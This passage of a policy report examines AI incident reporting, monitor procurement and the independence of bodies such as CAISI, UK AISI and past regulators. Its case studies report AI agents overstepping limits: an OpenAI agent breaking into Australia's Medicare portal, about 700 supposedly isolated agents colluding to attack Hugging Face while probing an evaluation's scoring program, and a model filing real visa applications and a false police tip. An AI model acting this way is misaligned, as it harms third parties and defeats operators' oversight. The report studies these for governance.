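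The contract would first have to define success, for instance as stopping 95% of unauthorised actions while interrupting no more than one harmless task in 1,000. These targets determine the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the first target, a monitor would have to stop all of 59 unauthorised attempts, or at least 92 of 93. To show that it meets the second, it would have to let about 3,000 harmless tasks through without interrupting any. These numbers hold only if the test tasks resemble real ones, so the contract should also specify which models and tools the agents in the test have, and require the test to include agents with instructions to evade the monitor.

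GSA should not judge the result, because it would be under pressure to show that its money was well spent. CAISI or UK AISI could run the test on hidden tasks, with the scoring rules fixed when the contract was signed, just as the FDA set its rules before the vaccine results came in. CAISI would need some protection from GSA's influence, because the two work together on other evaluations.

Payment would differ from Warp Speed's because software, unlike a vaccine dose, costs almost nothing to copy. A price per user would only discourage people from installing the monitor, so the government could instead pay a lump sum for an open licence. It might pay half when the monitor passes testing and the rest over three years, as long as the monitor keeps passing against newer models.

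This would not work for AI safety as a whole, which has no agreed measure of success comparable to the FDA's count of volunteers who fell ill. A government that tied a commitment to a poor measure could spend $200 million on a product that passes the test and fails in use. Grants are better for research whose result nobody can yet specify.

Companies would also have to believe that the government would pay. Congress made a similar promise credible in 2004, when it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks. Most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience, which is useful when it buys an existing AI system but would undermine a promise to buy a future one. GSA would have to give up most of that right, and companies would probably also want protection against being blacklisted.

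## Reporting and investigating incidents after release

A government department can cancel its contract when an AI system fails, but that doesn't help the system's other users, or people who never used it, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent broke into. Someone has to learn of the failure, find out why it happened and decide whether to punish the developer.

Collecting incident reports, investigating incidents and prosecuting companies are jobs that suit different bodies. An office that collects reports needs to hear of as many failures as possible, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), such reports can help prevent repeat incidents, reveal new risks, test safeguards and set insurance prices. An investigator takes on far fewer cases but needs access to the logs,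 the model and the engineers. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular company broke a particular rule, and the company has a right to defend itself.

A single body that did all three jobs would probably receive fewer reports, with less in them. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information. If an agent briefly escapes its sandbox and does no damage, nobody outside the company will know unless the company reports it. If that report goes to the office that imposes fines, the company's lawyers will want to say as little as possible. Serious accidents tend to become public anyway, so the unreported incidents would mostly be near misses.

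A law can protect incident reports without letting companies escape punishment by confessing. It can protect the report but not the facts in it, so that a prosecutor can still demand the logs separately. It can also punish companies for failing to report, which gives them a reason to report even damaging incidents.

### What must a developer report?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires reporting for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the EU's Act and code of practice.

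| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
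| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
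| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public-records law, but officials may share it with other authorities | Exempt from disclosure, but officials may share it with other authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. A developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, is bound only by the Act's vaguer deadline.

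In California, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53 and can pass incident reports to other agencies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the recipients can include the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The reports are exempt from public-records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from the attorney general, the official most likely to sue the developer.

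Nobody outside government yet knows how many reports California has received. The state's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, and New York's a year later. The public learns about incidents mostly from companies' own disclosures. In October, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

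SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of either event, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October fits these cases much better. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. If an attacker directed the agent, for example through instructions hidden on a web page, the agencies don't treat the event as primarily a control incident.

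The guidance, which is voluntary, asks developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting the system.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how much time a company and a government can each lose. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

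OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

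| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of billions of agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | No official had read the email |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
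| 15 September | The team confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline at 6pm | The agency's executives; the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefed the responsible minister's advisers | The office of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office told colleagues | The prime minister's office, other ministers, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
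| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before it told anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, but after OpenAI reported the breach, his government took nine days to inform his office.

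Services Australia rated the incident as low impact and focused on confirming and repairing the flaw, which was sensible given that it thought this was an ordinary security problem. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after one of Gallagher's advisers asked whether anyone had involved it. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An agency that has failed to notice a break-in has a reputation to protect, so it should not decide when the public finds out.

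If Australia had had a reporting law that covered this breach, and OpenAI's time to report had started on 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before the email. A single national office with staff on duty could also have saved most of the nine days inside the government. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Shortening that period would have taken better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in by itself.

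The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's definition, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach, because it injured nobody and the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI.

OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The company also said it would welcome compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering along with an AI safety law in 2027.

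Albanese set up a task force to review the government's processes, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with the forensic work (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government was therefore investigating its own failure as well as OpenAI's. Parliament provided the outside check by questioning Kwon in public and obtaining the documents at Senator Fatima Payman's request.

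### Private investigators at Hugging Face

Private groups conducted the outside investigations into the July breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cyber evaluation. On 26 August OpenAI published its account alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks.

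METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. It published these findings about six weeks after the attack. The public knows far less about why the Medicare agent acted as it did.

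But METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over logs or have its engineers answer questions. Like the AI institutes, it depends on developers for access to their next models. A public board with the power to demand evidence would not have to rely on developers' cooperation, and it could hire METR's specialists to do the analysis.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government has started on the collecting job. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October 2026. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the force's 120-day deadline from that meeting, which would make it 12 February 2027 rather than the beginning of that month.

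Jay Clayton chairs the task force. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the War Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times.

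Michael is designing a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has already told companies that they must report incidents as a national-security duty, but it named no penalties and no way to check compliance (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). Its charter includes the question of whether the law should require such reports. At its October meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks.

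The task force is not well placed to encourage candour from developers. Clayton has described the government as "the cop on the beat", and Ferguson's agency can sue companies for deceptive practices. Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures through a system built by an opponent. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November, to coordinate criminal and civil cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Developers will want to know whether their incident reports can reach the department's prosecutors. Clayton's task force could reassure them by giving the reports to a civilian office such as NIST, with written limits on who else may read them.

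Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. According to CNA, the task force met on 3 December with the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the commitments remain voluntary.

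### A channel between Washington and Beijing

If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might reasonably take it for espionage. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

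The US and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a channel helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. A government also can't explain an incident it hasn't heard about. If OpenAI had taken as long to tell the US government about a breach in Beijing as it took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident, the channel would have been useless for at least a month.

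### The National Transportation Safety Board

For about fifty years, American aviation has split three jobs among separate agencies. The FAA makes and enforces the rules, NASA collects confidential reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress decided that an investigator could not properly judge a department it belonged to, and made the board fully independent from April 1975. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Their five-year terms don't fully protect them from dismissal. President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

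After a major accident, NTSB investigators travel to the site and invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to help collect facts, since they know the aircraft best. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The staff then write the analysis themselves, publish the evidence and present their conclusions at a public meeting, where the board's members vote on the probable cause. The investigation usually takes one to two years, but the board normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month. The board can compel people to give evidence. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, though the parties can still use the underlying facts.

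The NTSB can recommend safety changes, but it can't ground an aircraft, write a rule or fine anyone. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. Within a month the board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

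The Transportation Secretary must now answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. An AI board could investigate as the NTSB does, with the developer and the victim supplying evidence and the board's staff interpreting it. It would have to work faster than the NTSB, because after two years the developer would probably have retired the model. Its recommendations would also need a regulator willing to act on them, as the NTSB's did in the case of the DC-10.

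### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Experienced analysts read it for urgent hazards, and if they find a serious one, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They may phone the sender with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the sender's name,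 and add the account to a public database.

The FAA may not use safety reports sent to NASA for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports. They can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, because people choose whether to send them.

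Anonymity would be harder to arrange for AI companies than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but anyone who follows the news can tell which company's model applied for 20 visas. The NASA system might therefore suit individual engineers better than companies. An engineer could report a near miss that managers had ignored, and the office could hide the engineer's name even if it could not hide the company's. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such protection.

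### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to apply the NTSB's approach to computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 on President Biden's orders. The board had part-time members from government and industry and, unlike the NTSB, could not compel anyone to give evidence.

Its best-known report examined a 2023 breach at Microsoft, in which hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, and they used it to forge login credentials. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed activity logs, which Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

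In September 2023 Microsoft published its theory that the hackers had found the key in data saved after a software crash. By November it had admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, because it had never found crash data containing the key. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board asked about it repeatedly. The board's report that April concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted the recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

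The board therefore achieved a good deal without legal power over the company, although another company might have refused to cooperate. Its position within the government was much weaker. In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board had been investigating how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into American telephone networks and had not yet published any findings.

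## Money, staff, legal authority and independence

A public body working on AI safety needs money, specialists, legal authority and enough independence to report bad news, and lacking one can make the others ineffective. The Cyber Safety Review Board had skilled members and a company willing to cooperate, but the government could end its work in a day. The European Commission can demand access to a developer's source code, but this power achieves little unless someone in its AI Office knows what to test. UK AISI has the specialists but has to ask for access. CAISI has specialists and access, but in 2026 White House officials decided what it could publish.

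One shortage can also cause another. An office with little money pays badly and loses staff to the developers. It then needs the developers' help to run its tests, which makes it harder to criticise them.

### Three offices compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15 million in 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) | No separate annual figure; about €46.5 million to set it up |
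| Technical staff | No official figure | More than 100 | More than 125 staff in all, including lawyers and policy specialists |
| Pay | Federal scales, mostly below $200,000 | About £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers and engineers | EU contract scales, starting at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month for specialists, before allowances |
| Legal basis | A decision of the executive branch, with no act of Congress | Part of the science ministry, with no act of Parliament | A Commission decision of January 2024, with powers under the AI Act |
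| Right of access to models | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | Can demand information and access |
| Freedom to publish | White House officials halted its model assessments in June 2026, with some later exceptions | Publishes under its own name, within its agreements with developers | Must protect trade secrets; no published evaluations by early December 2026 |

The British and European figures are official and date from 2024 and 2025, so both offices may have grown since. For CAISI, Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the $10 million that Congress provided. By its count, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the funding ratio at eight to one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual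 budget in about two hours.

The table leaves out much of the outside help these bodies receive. CAISI's budget doesn't include the salaries of specialists it borrows from other agencies and the national laboratories. UK AISI has priority on national supercomputers that other budgets paid for, but it also spends some of its own money on grants. The AI Office has many duties besides testing frontier models, and it buys outside expertise, including about €9 million of technical help with evaluating those models.

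None of the three can match the developers' pay. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, excluding shares. Some specialists take the pay cut anyway, and Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work. Such specialists presumably join because they expect the government to use their findings, so an office that loses influence will probably find it harder to recruit.

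### CAISI loses its standing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story. It was reasonable to object that Burns would oversee tests of models from his former employer and its competitors. But the government could have raised this objection before appointing him, or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

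Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took down the web page announcing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though CAISI continued testing. The department gave no public explanation, but the *Journal*'s sources said the instruction came from the White House, which was then finishing its executive order on frontier models.

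In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. The instruction makes some sense, because companies could get conflicting messages if one office published its own assessments while others were still designing a joint process. But some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memorandum issued around the same time mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

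If the reports had been halted only to implement the order, they should have resumed after the White House finished its framework in August. By November they had not, except for the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and October's guidance on AI incidents, which CAISI helped to write, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Neither document contained a full assessment of an American developer's unreleased model.

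CAISI also seems to have had little influence when the government stopped Anthropic's models in June. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on what the models could do and that his office had apparently tested the model days earlier. But the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In testimony to Congress, Jeffrey Kessler named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks, which suggests a larger role. Both accounts can be true if CAISI's results reached the people in charge but did not settle the argument.

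Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months. An official said his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head while continuing to run NIST. That month the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software flaws (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would soften CAISI's findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more money and attention.

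An elected president is entitled to set priorities for an executive branch office, and this record contains no evidence that anyone altered a test result. But when CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can no longer tell whether it found no danger or found one and was not allowed to report it.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so each administration can rename, redirect or close it. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to make CAISI permanent. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29–0 on 25 June, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action. The table describes the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text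 that members started from.

| Weakness | What the bill would do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Authorise $20 million a year | Congress would still have to provide the money in each budget |
| Staff | Allow up to 15 experts outside normal pay rules, at up to about $290,000 | Ordinary federal scales for everyone else |
| Legal basis | Establish the office by law | The law would expire after five years |
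| Access | Set up a process for classified and unclassified tests | Developers could refuse |
| Publication | Let the director publish evaluations | No duty to publish; developers could block release of information they supplied |
| Independence | Include the director in White House processes on AI policy, with direct advice to the National Security Council | The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term |

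The bill would have prevented only part of what happened in 2026. Fall would have had a right to take part in any formal White House process on AI policy, though not in private conversations with the president. The government could still have removed Burns, and a director under pressure could still have decided not to publish.

The bill also bars every level of government from regulating a developer's related activities on the basis of information the developer gives the office. That would encourage companies to be open, much as NASA's reporting system encourages pilots. But pre-release tests are meant to inform decisions about release, and if a developer ignored a dangerous result, CAISI might be unable to pass the evidence to an agency with the power to act. A better rule would protect voluntary disclosures from routine enforcement, except in cases of serious, imminent danger.

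Twenty million dollars is less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would take up nearly $4.4 million of that $20 million, before benefits. Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year and removing the cap on experts, but withdrew both amendments, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

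As of 18 November, AIP's page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* listed no action on the bill since the committee vote. Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill depends on the combined bill that Obernolte hopes for in December. If that fails, the AI Security and Innovation Act could be reintroduced in the new Congress, perhaps with more money.

### Where to put the office

NIST is not a regulator, so companies risk less by showing it their unreleased models, and it has long published test methods. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports a permanent CAISI at NIST but wants it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. That would suit NIST's strengths, though it could leave much of the frontier testing to security agencies. NIST's parent department, Commerce, exists to promote economic growth. H.R.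 9363 would give the testing office some of the same mission, because it lists supporting continued American leadership in AI alongside measuring risk.

According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered the Energy, War and State departments instead. Energy has the best facilities, but the companies it would test also support its Genesis Mission. The War Department knows the most about military uses, but it is a major customer and has been fighting Anthropic in court. Developers would have reason to be cautious with it, and the public would probably see very few results. The State Department could negotiate joint tests with other countries but has little capacity to run them.

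Moving CAISI out of NIST and making it a separate agency inside Commerce would give its director more standing. The Great American AI Act draft proposed this, and H.R. 9363 allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study it. The new agency would have to pay for its own lawyers, recruiters and computer security, which would take a large share of $20 million.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. Such a body could afford to match the salaries AI developers pay. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and an AI equivalent would need a supervisor with similar powers.

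The case for leaving CAISI at NIST looks strongest for now, provided Congress requires CAISI to publish and gives its director a fixed term. CAISI already borrows secure rooms and nuclear specialists from the Department of Energy and can continue to do so. It could not so easily get a reputation for neutrality from a military or promotional department.

### How an overseer comes to serve the industry

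An overseer can start to serve the companies it oversees without anyone taking a bribe. Economists call this capture. One possible cause is secondment, in which a company or university lends an employee to the government for a year or two. Secondment brings in current knowledge that training courses can't supply, but the employee may expect to return to that employer. American conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, including their shares. A testing office might therefore have to exclude its best-informed expert from work on a former employer's models, or require the expert to sell shares that may be worth more than a lifetime of government pay.

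The evidence on officials who leave for industry is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI testers have an incentive to be tough, since developers want to hire people who are good at finding flaws. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a tester might not want to offend one of them. A waiting period before testers can join a developer would help, though a long one would put off recruits.

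Dependence on voluntary access is probably the more serious problem for AI institutes, because it affects even staff who never plan to work for a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by the developers or by firms the developers choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. That would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but they would still need access to the models. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, addresses that need more directly.

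### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors and told the AEC both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers.

The two duties soon conflicted. In June 1956 the AEC's expert safety committee reported that too little was known to guarantee the safety of an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC granted a construction permit in August and refused to publish the report. Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 loose metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. Congress had already dealt with the secrecy in 1957, when it established the safety committee in law and required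 its reports on reactor applications to be made public, a stronger rule than the optional publication in H.R. 9363.

In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted reactors, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. This arrangement's weakness became obvious as reactors grew larger. If a main pipe burst, emergency water had to reach the core before the fuel melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam kept much of the water out. Milton Shaw, who controlled the AEC's safety research, also ran its reactor development programme and gave priority to a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year, several AEC scientists testified that they doubted the agency's emergency cooling rules.

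Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate energy agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development. The split removed promotion from the regulator's duties but could not immediately change the views of its staff, most of whom had come from the AEC.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators wrongly cut off emergency cooling water before they understood the problem. An inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent over a year pressing his superiors to act on the incident. In March 1979 the same combination of failures partly melted the core at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the NRC had kept some of the outlook of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had promoted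 nuclear power as well as regulating it.

The split also took the national laboratories and most test reactors away from the regulator. Congress partly made up for this by giving the NRC its own research office and requiring the energy agency to make its facilities available. The NRC could therefore commission independent research, but often from laboratories that belonged to the department promoting nuclear power. An AI regulator that relied on the Department of Energy's computers would be in a similar position.

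The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence is still not secure half a century after its creation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to adopt deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and enforced safety rules on their rigs. The government's share often exceeded $10 billion a year, which gave politicians of both parties a reason to want more drilling.

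MMS also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. It had considered making safety management plans compulsory in 1991, but after industry opposition it left them voluntary for nearly two decades. The department's inspector general found that between 2002 and 2006 about a third of the staff in a Denver office that handled oil payments accepted gifts from oil companies. The inspector general also found that an inspector in Louisiana carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

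On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. A national commission later found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had lacked the money, training and technical expertise to oversee deepwater drilling, and that revenue had distracted its leaders from safety. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up in May, before the well was under control. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. A year later the rest of MMS became two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety.

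The division freed safety officials from revenue targets, and the department made safety management plans compulsory in October 2010. The division did less to improve the safety bureau's competence, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau still relied on outdated investigation policies from before the disaster. Reorganising also caused difficulties, because the leasing and safety bureaus had to divide specialists who had worked together and write agreements for sharing their data.

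Separation did not reduce the cost of hiring petroleum engineers. Congress let the bureaus pay some engineers up to 25% more, but the bureaus still had trouble competing for recruits with the companies whose rigs they inspected.
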